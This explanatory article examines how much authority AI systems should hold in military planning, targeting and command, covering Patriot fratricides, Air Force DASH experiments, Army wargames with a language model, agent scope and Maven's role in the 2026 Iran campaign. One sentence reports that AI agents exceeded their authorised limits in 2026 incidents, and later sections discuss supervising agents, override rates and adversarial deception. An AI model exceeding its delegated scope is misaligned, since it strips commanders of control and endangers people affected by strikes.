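# Giving AI Systems Authority in Military Command and Diplomacy

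## What authority means and which kinds of machine might hold it

Military command and diplomacy both depend on authority, the recognised right to make a decision that others must carry out or that binds an institution. A commander uses it to order a brigade to move, and a government's representative uses it to sign a treaty that binds the government. Since the 1970s organisations have used decision-support systems, software that informs or recommends while a person formally decides. In 1984 the US Army fielded an air-defence system that could launch missiles without an operator's approval. Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to engineered systems that learn from data and produce predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. AI systems now do more of this work, including sorting intelligence, drafting plans and recommending targets. Researchers have also built experimental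 ones that negotiate or play a commander's part in war games.

How much a state should let such systems decide is disputed. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that the debate suffers from treating military AI as one thing, because criticism of one type of system often does not apply to another. Authority also takes many forms, from a weapon's permission to fire in self-defence to a president's power to end a war, and an objection to delegating one may not apply to another.

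### Grades of authority

Three grades of authority are enough for most purposes: advising, acting within delegated limits, and commanding other people or binding a state. When a machine advises, nothing happens until a person acts on its output. Delegation means handing a decision to a subordinate or a machine within stated limits while the delegator stays responsible. The machine then acts itself, and the delegator can narrow the limits or withdraw the delegation. Whoever commands others or binds a state can also delegate, so a mistake spreads to everyone who has to obey.

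In a military staff, preparing a decision is separate from making it. Staff officers gather information, work out several courses of action (each a complete option for carrying out a mission) and track orders once they go out. A staff officer may write every word of an order, but it has force only because the commander issues it. Similarly, a drafter in a foreign ministry may write a treaty clause that reaches the final text unchanged, but an ambassador needs authority from the state to sign the treaty, usually in a document called full powers. In principle, then, a machine could do nearly all the work of a military staff or a treaty section without holding any authority.

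Command is legal authority over military forces together with responsibility for what they do. *The Autonomous Conductor*, a spring 2026 article from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, compares the commander to an orchestra conductor, who sets tempo and style while the musicians play the notes and sometimes have room to improvise. In what armies call mission command, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and lets them decide how. The commander remains responsible, and can be criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that he or she failed to prevent or punish. A machine cannot at present bear this responsibility, because no court can try it. A superior can still delegate to a machine and answer for the result, as with a human subordinate, but it is much harder to see how a machine could be the commander.

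Authority is also separate from ability. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, gives an example from the US Army's Patriot, a system of radar, computers and missiles that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. After Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Air Force barred them from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controlling authority specifically allowed it. The units lost the authority to fire on their own, although their radar and missiles were as capable as before.

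### How people and machines have divided the work

Research on which jobs to give to machines began with air traffic control. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report that set out, in eleven statements, what people did better than the machines of the day and what those machines did better than people. de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint the original. People came out ahead in six abilities:

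- detecting small amounts of light or sound
- perceiving patterns
- improvising and using flexible procedures
- storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part at the right time
- reasoning inductively
- exercising judgment

Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force precisely, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, computing, and doing many things at once.

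A book chapter on O'Reilly's platform calls the Fitts list "obviously out of date" because sensors and computers now outperform people in several of its categories. Fitts and his co-authors expected this, and wrote that they could not foresee what machines people would build. Other critics object to the method itself. According to de Winter and Dodou, Sidney Dekker and David Woods rejected the idea that a designer can replace a human weakness with a machine's strength without changing anything else, since the new machine gives its users new strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a rough theory of what gets automated, since people tend to automate the tasks that machines perform better and have little reason to automate the rest.

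The 1951 report set out to find a general answer to "dividing responsibility between men and machines", but its list of eleven statements compares only their abilities and does not address authority. Even if a program chose routes for supply convoys better than every officer in a headquarters, its skill would not determine who may order the drivers onto the road or who answers if the convoy is lost.

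A second approach grades the relationship between person and machine. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of underwater vehicles, and their scale of ten levels has spread far beyond that field. The version in the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, comes to this when numbered from the bottom:

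1. The system offers no assistance.
2. It offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. It narrows the selection to a few.
4. It suggests one alternative.
5. It executes an action if the user approves.
6. It gives the user a limited time to veto an action before executing it.
7. It executes an action and then informs the user.
8. It executes an action and informs the user only on request.
9. It executes an action and informs the user only if its own program finds this necessary.
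10. It acts without human intervention.

The military's "loop" terms divide the same scale more coarsely. Up to level 5, the human is in the loop and must approve each action. At level 6, the human is on the loop and can only stop the action. From about level 7, the human is out of the loop and has no part in the decision.

These terms do not match official ones exactly. The 2023 US definition, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so a weapon with a human on the loop is still autonomous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement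 on what the term means. The distinction between "in" and "on" the loop matters in current policy. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine that describes possible future systems in which AI would initiate actions while people monitor. At present, a person initiates them. Bloomberg's account of the document, in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes a Pentagon official as saying that a human "is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true, because the official described present practice and the doctrine describes a possible future in which humans move from in the loop to on it.

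A single level from one to ten also doesn't show which parts of a task are automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A headquarters might let software collect and merge every sensor feed without human help but leave the choice of action entirely to an officer.

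### One air-defence decision at two settings

Patriot shows how the stages and levels relate, because the same equipment runs in two modes. The table arranges Hawley's breakdown of a single engagement by the four stages. Where the modes differ, it also gives the level on the ten-point scale.

| Stage | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Radar detects and classifies an object; operators add outside information | The same |
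| Analysing it | Is the object hostile, and a valid target under the rules of engagement? | The same |
| Selecting a decision | The system does not fire unless an operator authorises it (level 5) | The system fires unless an operator halts it (level 6) |
| Acting | The missile flies to the target; an operator can abort it in flight | The same |

On paper, the two modes differ by one level in one row. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, call the first arrangement management by consent and the second management by exception. They report that operators in automatic mode had about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision, which they judge too short to sort out false targets on the screen or to check by other means whether an aircraft was friendly. The operators therefore also contribute less to the analysis stage, even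 though nobody has changed the setting for that stage.

The second shooting in 2003 shows how an error can pass through the stages. After a Patriot had destroyed a British Tornado, units kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, apparently because commanders wanted a second look before anything fired. Some days later, radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's engagements ordered the launchers back to ready, meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the order was in effect an order to fire. A missile launched at the false target, locked on to a nearby US Navy F-18 and destroyed it. The fault began in the first stage and got through the third because the human check depended on a launcher setting whose effect changed with the mode, and the director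 either did not know the mode or forgot it. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 ballistic-missile engagements in that war hit friendly aircraft.

There is still a serious argument for the automatic setting. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and grew steadily more doubtful about its automation, accepts that a ballistic-missile engagement is too complex and too fast for a person to approve each step. When the Air Force took back the authority to fire, it made the system safe for friendly pilots but, in his view, removed it from combat.

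Official guidance differs on how much automation to allow. The FAA advises that automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred option, which is level 4, for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. An earlier version of the US Department of Defense's weapons directive allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases and crewed vehicles against attacks too sudden or too numerous for people to handle, though not to select people as targets. The 2023 version keeps a looser general standard, requiring designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Speed justifies a higher level of automation in some settings, but only against threats that are too fast for people. Patriot's designers took its automatic firing logic from Safeguard, which was designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there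 was little else to hit, whereas Patriot operated at lower altitudes among friendly aircraft.

Supervising a machine is demanding. According to the FAA, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads people to miss the automation's failures or to follow it despite contrary evidence. Early training may help new users avoid the second error, but it does less to help people notice failures or to prevent experts' errors. US policy had long required "positive human control" over such systems, but Hawley found that in practice this could mean little more than having somebody at the console. He writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect a fully automated one.

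Lowering the level of automation also causes problems. Cummings and colleagues list overload, inconsistency and boredom among the results of too little automation, and lost skills and poor situational awareness among the results of too much. They describe an experiment in which operators supervising missiles in flight did markedly worse with 16 than with 8 or 12, even though they gave only high-level instructions. A system at level 3 or 4, which only gives advice, has no formal authority but can still determine the outcome. Project Ploughshares warns that a decision aid which presents one option or a short list makes other options hard to choose, so the commander remains formally in charge of a choice that the software has mostly made.

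### Kinds of machine

The oldest kind of machine runs on fixed rules. Early decision-support systems used elaborate decision trees, and Patriot's firing logic is also rule-based. Such programs are fast and consistent, and an engineer can trace why they gave a particular output, but they fail in situations that the rule-writers did not foresee. Hawley calls them "brittle" and attributes this to black-and-white algorithms that have little capacity for ambiguous cases.

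Classifiers learn from examples to assign a label or a probability to something new, such as whether a shape is a tank or a face matches a name. They can search more imagery than any team of analysts could. They are more accurate when the new case closely resembles the training examples, and a label carries no information about whether anyone should act on it. Outsiders can find it hard to establish how reliable a classifier is. Wood and colleagues cite the facial-recognition company Clearview AI, which has offered its services to Ukraine and claims to have 10 billion images, 2 billion of them from Russian social media, while the system's overall reliability remains unclear.

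Game-trained planners learn to choose sequences of actions by playing a game or simulation many times, often against copies of themselves, and strengthening whatever leads to a better score. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman play at chess, shogi and Go this way. The method suits problems with clear rules, a score and a simulator that needs little computing power. War has none of these in a reliable form, and a planner will exploit any error in the simulator as readily as a real weakness in the enemy. Strong play in ordinary games can also hide weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that beat a superhuman Go program in more than 97 per cent of games by creating unusual positions that the program misjudged.

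Language models are AI systems trained on text that answer, plan and argue in words. They are broader than the other kinds of machine, since one model can summarise a report, draft an order, translate a communiqué and list objections to a plan. They also produce false statements in the same fluent prose as true ones, and their answers can shift with the wording of a question. An AI agent is a language model with tools, memory and a goal, so that it takes a series of actions itself. This matters a good deal for authority, because a model that only gave advice can act once someone gives it a password and permission to send messages, and a small early mistake can then shape every later step. An agent therefore needs a defined scope, meaning the actions and targets its principal has authorised, and some means of keeping it within that scope.

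Real products combine these kinds. According to Wood and colleagues, MetaConstellation, a data platform from the US company Palantir, uses classifiers to find objects in imagery, user-set rules to trigger alerts, and a language interface to answer questions in plain English. A commander who trusts "the system" is therefore trusting three kinds of component that fail in different ways, and a clearly worded answer from the language interface may depend on an uncertain label from the classifiers.

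The last kind of machine, a system better than people at everything, including strategy and persuasion, does not exist. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three roles for such a system. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command, then stops and waits for the next. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in pursuit of broad and possibly very long-range goals. These roles increase in authority, much as advice, delegated action and command do. The oracle has the least authority, but that does not necessarily make it safe.

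Bostrom is more cautious. He argues that an oracle, which only answers questions, is easier to confine, and people can check some of its answers before using them. But an oracle still gives enormous power to whoever controls it, as does a genie, which carries out commands, and there is little protection if that person is foolish or malicious. Builders could in theory design a sovereign, which pursues broad goals on its own, so that no operator could hijack it. They would then have to get its goals right the first time, because nobody could be sure of correcting it afterwards.

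Four questions help establish what authority a state has given, or would give, a machine. The first is what the machine may decide. The answer must specify the grade of authority and the stages of the task, since "it only supports decisions" can describe both level 2 and level 4. The second is how well the machine decides in real use, compared with the people who would otherwise do the job. The third is who can overrule it, and whether that person has the time and information to do so as well as the right. The fourth is who answers for the result. After the loss of the F-18, an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, saying he should have terminated the engagement once the missile was in the air. Hawley thought the reprimand undeserved because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

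## AI as planning staff in the US military

An AI system that drafts plans for a commander has the lowest grade of authority, because it only advises. The US Air Force tried software in this role in three 2025 experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Companies had about two weeks to write planning tools, and military crews tested them in simulated battles in Las Vegas. After the third experiment, in September, the Air Force reported that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people wrote.

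### What the 97 per cent means

Both percentages come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force press article from January 2026 that quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who headed the team that led the experiment. Six companies and one group of military programmers built tools for the experiment, and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base and protecting a disabled Navy ship (Breaking Defense, *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026). People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which ranged from the commander's intent, a broad statement of what the commander wants to achieve, to spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance.

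People typically took about 19 minutes to produce their courses of action. Ohlund said that AI systems could do it in under a minute and that the best of them reached 97 per cent accuracy. War on the Rocks, a US defence publication, later attributed both figures to a single system, but Ohlund gave the speed for AI systems in general, so the most accurate one may not have been the fastest.

Henley does not report who graded the plans, how many they graded or how the other tools scored. War on the Rocks explains "viable and tactically valid" as meaning that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. A plan that meets this standard can still be a poor choice, for example if it uses scarce missiles on a minor target. The comparison is also between the best of several tools and the human crews as a whole.

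Ohlund gave Breaking Defense further reasons for caution. The company behind the 97 per cent result had cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted the written guidance into a form its software could use. The crews had to absorb the same material under deliberate time pressure, and most of them knew air operations much better than the naval, space and cyber problems in the scenario. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. The software did outperform the crews, but only at that step, with prepared data and against overloaded people doing partly unfamiliar work.

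In the second sprint, in July, some tools made subtle mistakes. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, gave an example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*: a tool might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a cloudy day. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (confident but false outputs) in the third sprint, but the simulation could not fully include weather, so staff added airfield closures and delays by hand. The better result is therefore little evidence that the tools had stopped making mistakes like the one Claude described.

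### Why the speed claims differ

Officials and reporters have described the gain in speed as sevenfold, sixteenfold and 400-fold. These figures differ in large part because each sprint covered a different function. Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* describes the three functions, and Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* gives the results of the first sprint.

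| Sprint in 2025 | Software's task | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Recommend possible actions against a target | Decisions seven times faster | Errors on a par with people's |
| Second | Rank the weapons best suited to each action | 16 times faster; also 8 seconds against 16 minutes | Errors on a par with people's |
| Third | Add the supporting forces that the chosen weapon needs | Up to 90 per cent faster; under 1 minute against about 19 | Best tool 97 per cent viable, people 48 per cent |

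The reported speed gains vary most for the second sprint. Claude said that the software produced ten options in roughly eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes, so the software produced its set of options 120 times faster. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) instead compared options per second, which gives a factor of 400. Ohlund's figure for the same sprint was sixteenfold, and the Air Force has not explained the gap. He may have included the time that crews spent reading and choosing, since the final demonstrations compared crews with and without the software. In the third sprint, the official cut of 90 per cent from 19 minutes would leave almost two minutes, so "under one minute" implies a slightly larger cut. These figures do not form a trend, because the task and the way of counting changed each time.

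In the second sprint, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. These solutions were matches between weapons and targets, not complete plans. Each tool produced about 300 per problem, far more than a crew could read in the time. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, although a single correction would have raised that above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, a list of 6,000 would contain about 1,800 invalid ones. Crews therefore depend on the software to put good options at the top.

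In May 2026 the Air Force combined all three functions in one experiment. A captain said that his team had needed up to an hour for one tasking and could now complete five or six in that time. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was continuing (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). He has also said that the Air Force wants computers to take over preparing options for space and cyber operations. Air battle managers, who have no authority to order these operations, prepare the options for a general who does.

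### Officers and a language model in wargames

The DASH figures concern the quality of plans, but two US Army exercises in July 2025 give some idea of how such tools affect their users. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe officers working with Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran the language model GPT-4o on a classified network.

In a game about the Army's Pacific command, the organisers first discouraged a team from using Donovan because of problems in earlier trials. Once they allowed it, the officers immediately asked Donovan for solutions, and it produced a plan that looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed the flaw half an hour into the game, yet one of them still deferred to the tool, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay. Wilcox and Metcalf call this anchoring, meaning that the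 first answer people see narrows what they consider afterwards.

In the other exercise, trainee strategists had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. They settled on a policy far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so officers do not always follow the system's advice. But neither they nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan, which the facilitator considered a serious omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that language models cannot reason abductively, by which they mean drawing inferences about an unprecedented problem.

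One omission is weak evidence for such a general claim. Nothing in the scenario mentioned Taiwan, the students missed it too, and Wilcox and Metcalf do not report anyone asking Donovan what the proposals had left out. They call the evidence from both games anecdotal and accept that the technology has since advanced. Anchoring is the more lasting concern. Better models may make it worse, because users get less practice at doubting a tool that makes fewer mistakes.

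They advise planners to think a problem through before consulting the tool, and to stop using it whenever they no longer understand their own plan. DASH encouraged the reverse order. One of its participants, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, praised the software for giving her team a "solid starting point". She also described some of its outputs as about 80 per cent solutions, which leaves the crew to work out the rest after the software has framed the problem.

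### Cheap prediction and the value of judgement

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) argues on economic grounds that officers become more necessary when software can produce plans in seconds. It divides a decision into four parts, which Georgia Tech summarises as data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means interpreting the data, and judgement means working out the best way to act given one's goals and values. Machine learning has made prediction easy, which makes the things people need alongside it more valuable, as cheap cars make good roads more valuable. Here those things are reliable data and clear judgement, which both tend to be scarce in war.

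The DASH results support the point about data, since the most accurate tool belonged to the company that had prepared its data most thoroughly. The point about judgement is harder to assess. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that in the second sprint the tools ranked their recommendations by the commander's intent and the changing situation (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*), and choosing the best option given someone's goals sounds much like judgement.

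One reply is that the software only predicts which option the commander would prefer, using goals a person has already set, but this holds only if those goals cover the case. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a missile battery quickly and with few losses. Software can rank a fast, dangerous strike against a slow, safe one only if it has a value for how much delay is acceptable to save one aircraft. If the commander has not set that value, it will come from the programmers' weights or the model's training, and the commander may never notice that there was a choice to make.

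Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument therefore needs some adjustment. With ranking software, routine judgement takes less effort, including some of the judgement that staff officers now supply. The remaining judgement becomes more valuable, but much of it happens earlier, when someone writes the intent and sets the weights.

### A smaller headquarters

A 2026 proposal in War on the Rocks would reorganise headquarters around such tools. Military staffs are large because no commander can absorb everything relevant to a decision, so each section follows its own part of the situation and keeps a running estimate, an assessment it updates as events change. The proposal would reduce the number of people who collect data, merge reports and assemble briefings, but largely keep those who coordinate that information, challenge it and are accountable for it. The Pentagon would try the design in a single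 headquarters first.

The military argument for using AI as planning staff is about survival as much as efficiency. A smaller staff needs less equipment and gives off fewer electronic signals, which makes it harder for drones and long-range weapons to find. Part of the technology is already in service. Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, turns intelligence into options for commanders within seconds.

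One objection to small staffs is that losses disrupt them more easily. A large staff can lose a section chief in a crisis and keep working because several other people know the job. In a small staff, that loss may remove the only person who understood the fuel plan. Dispersal makes a hit less likely, but each hit does more damage when the staff is small. If the network also fails, the survivors have to plan by hand, which they may be out of practice at doing. War on the Rocks acknowledges these risks and also warns of deception. An enemy could feed the software decoy formations and false signals without breaking into it, and fewer analysts would be there to notice.

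The savings may also be smaller than they look. According to the abstract reprinted in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay expect military organisations that adopt AI to become more complex, because they must manage data and judgement across many kinds of decision. A headquarters could have to replace some of the posts it cuts with new ones for people who prepare data and check outputs. Officers also learn to challenge estimates partly by producing many themselves, and Wilcox and Metcalf note that this kind of judgement often takes a whole career to build. A headquarters that keeps its experts but removes the junior work would need another way to train their replacements.

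### Mission command and agents

In DASH and in the proposed headquarters, a person still decides on each plan. An AI agent that carries out tasks itself needs standing instructions. Mission command looks like a natural model for them, since a user also gives an agent a goal and lets it choose the method.

Wilcox and Metcalf think the resemblance is misleading. US Army doctrine bases mission command on mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative. It also separates the art of command, which includes judgement and leadership, from the science of control, which covers the systems and procedures that support a commander. Wilcox and Metcalf would let machines help only with control. They believe that good commanders have an emotional bond with their troops and an intuitive sense of what those troops can do, and that no automated tool can reproduce either.

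Their more practical argument draws on hard cases from the historian Lawrence Freedman. A subordinate's initiative may in effect replace the commander's goal with a new one, or may succeed only if someone releases reserves or takes resources from a neighbouring unit. Officers who understand the wider purpose will often see that they should call headquarters before taking such a step, but an AI agent may treat it as one more way to reach its goal.

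An AI agent may not need an emotional bond to get this right, since a rule could bar it from using another unit's resources. But every such rule removes some of the freedom that mission command is meant to give, and nobody can write one for every situation. A commander who cannot rely on an agent's understanding ends up giving it detailed orders and a narrow scope. The agent may still be useful, but the commander loses the main benefit of mission command. That benefit is greatest when communications fail and subordinates must adapt alone, which is also when nobody can correct an agent.

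### Two ways to set an agent's limits

Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks and also conducts cyberattacks, gives AI agents more freedom as their record improves. Its Task Force Lexington began in April 2026 with agents for a few jobs, such as data engineer and exploitation analyst, and has since mapped out a full Cyber Protection Team of agents. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank told a conference in October that human teams check the agents' work every day, retrain the agents when necessary and consider which tasks they could do alone, MeriTalk reported. He said that, for now, all the work still has a human in the loop.

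The Army is already preparing to give AI more independence. Through its separate Project Griffin, it is seeking agents that detect intruders on its networks and respond within limits that a human operator has set. That would be delegated action, a grade above the advice that the DASH tools gave.

*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for the Brazilian armed forces that sets an agent's access and freedom according to the kind of work it does.

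| Type of work | What the agent may do | What stays with people |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Search and combine non-sensitive data with the most freedom; write reports | Any action that affects operational systems |
| Strategic | Use high-level intelligence to produce analyses and scenarios | All decisions, by generals and the defence ministry |
| Operational | Combine data from a theatre of war; propose courses of action | Approval, by the operational commander |
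| Tactical | Read live sensor data; issue immediate alerts and suggestions | Direct control of anything that affects weapons |

The design is a concept without a prototype, and it restricts the agents more than its description of their autonomy suggests. Even the administrative agent, which has the most freedom of the four, can only produce reports and analyses. The agents differ mainly in what they may read and how much they may do before a person looks at the result.

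The American method can adjust an agent's freedom to its record, but on its own it sets no upper limit, so a long run of good work could put an agent in a role where one mistake would be disastrous. The Brazilian method limits an agent's freedom according to the damage it could do, but does not adjust that freedom for performance. The two methods could be combined by letting the role set the most freedom an agent may ever have and the agent's record determine how much of that it gets.

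### Whether a good junior record predicts good senior conduct

Armies promote people partly on their records, and there are sensible reasons to do the same with AI agents. A record shows how a system behaves on real work with real data, which a laboratory test may not. An agent that regularly invents facts in supply reports should not write attack plans. A bad record in junior work is strong evidence against promoting an agent, though a good record is weaker evidence in favour.

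Senior work differs in kind from junior staff work, which consists largely of short tasks with answers that someone can check. A campaign involves long chains of dependent decisions, often with no agreed answer even afterwards. Braga and colleagues cite research in which agents based on language models did well on short tasks but got much worse on long ones, as they forgot earlier information and their errors accumulated. The Air Force is moving its tests toward problems without agreed answers. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, an article on a July 2026 sprint, Ohlund describes giving crews ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer. The article includes no performance figures, and a viability score would reveal less on problems like these.

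Lexington's agents also build their records while people check them daily, and the purpose of promotion is to check them less. The good behaviour of a person or a machine under close supervision is only indirect evidence of how they will behave without it, and AI agents exceeded their authorised limits in several incidents in 2026. With human officers, an army can also rely on years of acquaintance, shared training and the threat of punishment.

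A clean record is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems when an agent works at machine speed. If an agent completes 1,000 independent tasks without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors is below about 3 in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. At 10,000 tasks a day, that could allow up to about 30 serious errors a day. This estimate applies only to the same version of the agent doing similar tasks. Each retraining improves the agent but makes its earlier record a less reliable guide. Copies of an agent share its flaws, so giving one model more authority at 50 headquarters could lead to the same mistake at all of them.

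A better basis for promotion would be a trial of the senior role in simulation, including long tasks, bad data and deliberate deception. Braga and colleagues propose suitable measures for a future prototype, including how often hostile instructions succeed, how performance changes with task length, and how often people override the agent. A falling override rate may mean that the agent has improved or that its supervisors have stopped checking its work. An army could find out which by planting known errors in the agent's work and counting how many the supervisors catch.

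## AI agents in targeting and who answers for a strike

The Air Force's planning tools gave crews options for simulated battles. In targeting, the options are people and places to attack, and US forces used software to identify and rank them in the 2026 war with Iran. Officials say a person decides on every strike. Critics reply that the software has often settled the important questions before anyone approves a strike.

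### From detection to strike

Armed forces call the process of finding and striking a target the kill chain. Its six steps, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional debate, are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The US military's main software for this work is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which began in 2017 as a project to search drone footage for militant hideouts. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how much more it does now.

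Suppose a missile launcher leaves its shelter. Satellites, drones, radar and intercepted communications each pick up signs of it, image-recognition software may label the vehicle, and Maven combines the reports into a shared picture. Maven can then propose the launcher as a target, rank it against others, find the friendly unit best placed to hit it, and suggest a weapon and a direction of attack. A commander selects a strike package on the same screen, and a crew fires. Afterwards, the system reviews the damage reports and produces a new target list within minutes.

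Language models entered this process in late 2024, when Anthropic's Claude became part of Maven. Accounts of their role differ. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that they scan and summarise documents, while Klare writes that the combined system can generate target lists by category and rank them by strategic importance.

Maven was weak at recognising objects, at least in earlier versions. It identified them correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent.

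Fixed targets such as barracks go through a slower process. Former military officials told Albergotti that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of such sites, built by analysts over decades and examined by military lawyers. Reviewers look at each site again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. The decision that a building is military may therefore be years old when Maven ranks the building.

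### Agent Network

The Pentagon launched Agent Network on 25 June 2026, almost four months after the war began. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the system's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into "clearly presented options for commanders within seconds". Palantir supplies the underlying command software, and a smaller company, Lumbra, supplies the technology that coordinates the agents. The Pentagon's digital and AI office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America.

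The department states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. MeriTalk reports that its first uses will be military decision-making and predictive targeting, supervised by people. This is advice, as the earlier sections use the term. But an agent that scans constantly must also choose which findings to turn into options, and the department's announcement does not explain how it chooses.

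Some outsiders doubt that agents are ready for this. Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argues that a language model performs a limited number of operations for each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes, so it will make errors on tasks that need more computation, however fluent its answer. His argument applies most clearly to a model working alone, since an agent can hand a hard calculation to ordinary software. Supervision may prove a harder problem. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the programme was enthusiastic about letting staff build their own agents, but told Defense One (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026) that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing them all will be nearly impossible.

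### AI in the campaign against Iran

The US campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. By the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. On 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed that his forces were using AI tools to sift data and said these could cut work that took hours or days to seconds. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* notes that he did not name the systems. The next day, at a Palantir conference, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described how Maven lets users go from identifying a target to acting on it in one system.

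Stanley later said in a sworn declaration that AI had enabled US forces to use over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours, an average of one target about every three minutes. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed the declaration as authentic. In the passage published by The Debrief, Stanley credits Maven's "frontier workflows" and presents the result as an example of what a government version of Grok, xAI's language model, can do, but he does not specify which part of the work Grok did. The Decoder repeats earlier press reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

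Official statements establish that AI helped identify priority targets, match weapons to them and speed up planning. There are no public figures on how many suggestions people rejected, how long they spent on each or how many suggestions were wrong. It is also unclear how many targets came from software and how many from lists people had compiled before the war.

### The school at Minab

The best-documented error of the campaign happened on its first day, when two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, but officials involved in it described its findings to Bloomberg, whose account appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

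The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that it had been walled off and had separate entrances by 2017, and that it had a football pitch and play markings in 2018. One US analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system with no link to the main targeting database. The database's old entry for the site went into Maven with other candidates, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day.

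Several things made it less likely that anyone would notice. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven let staff do hours of work on target lists in several minutes. Cuts had reduced Central Command's civilian-protection team from ten people to one, and nobody on the team reviewed the site. Some personnel also expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

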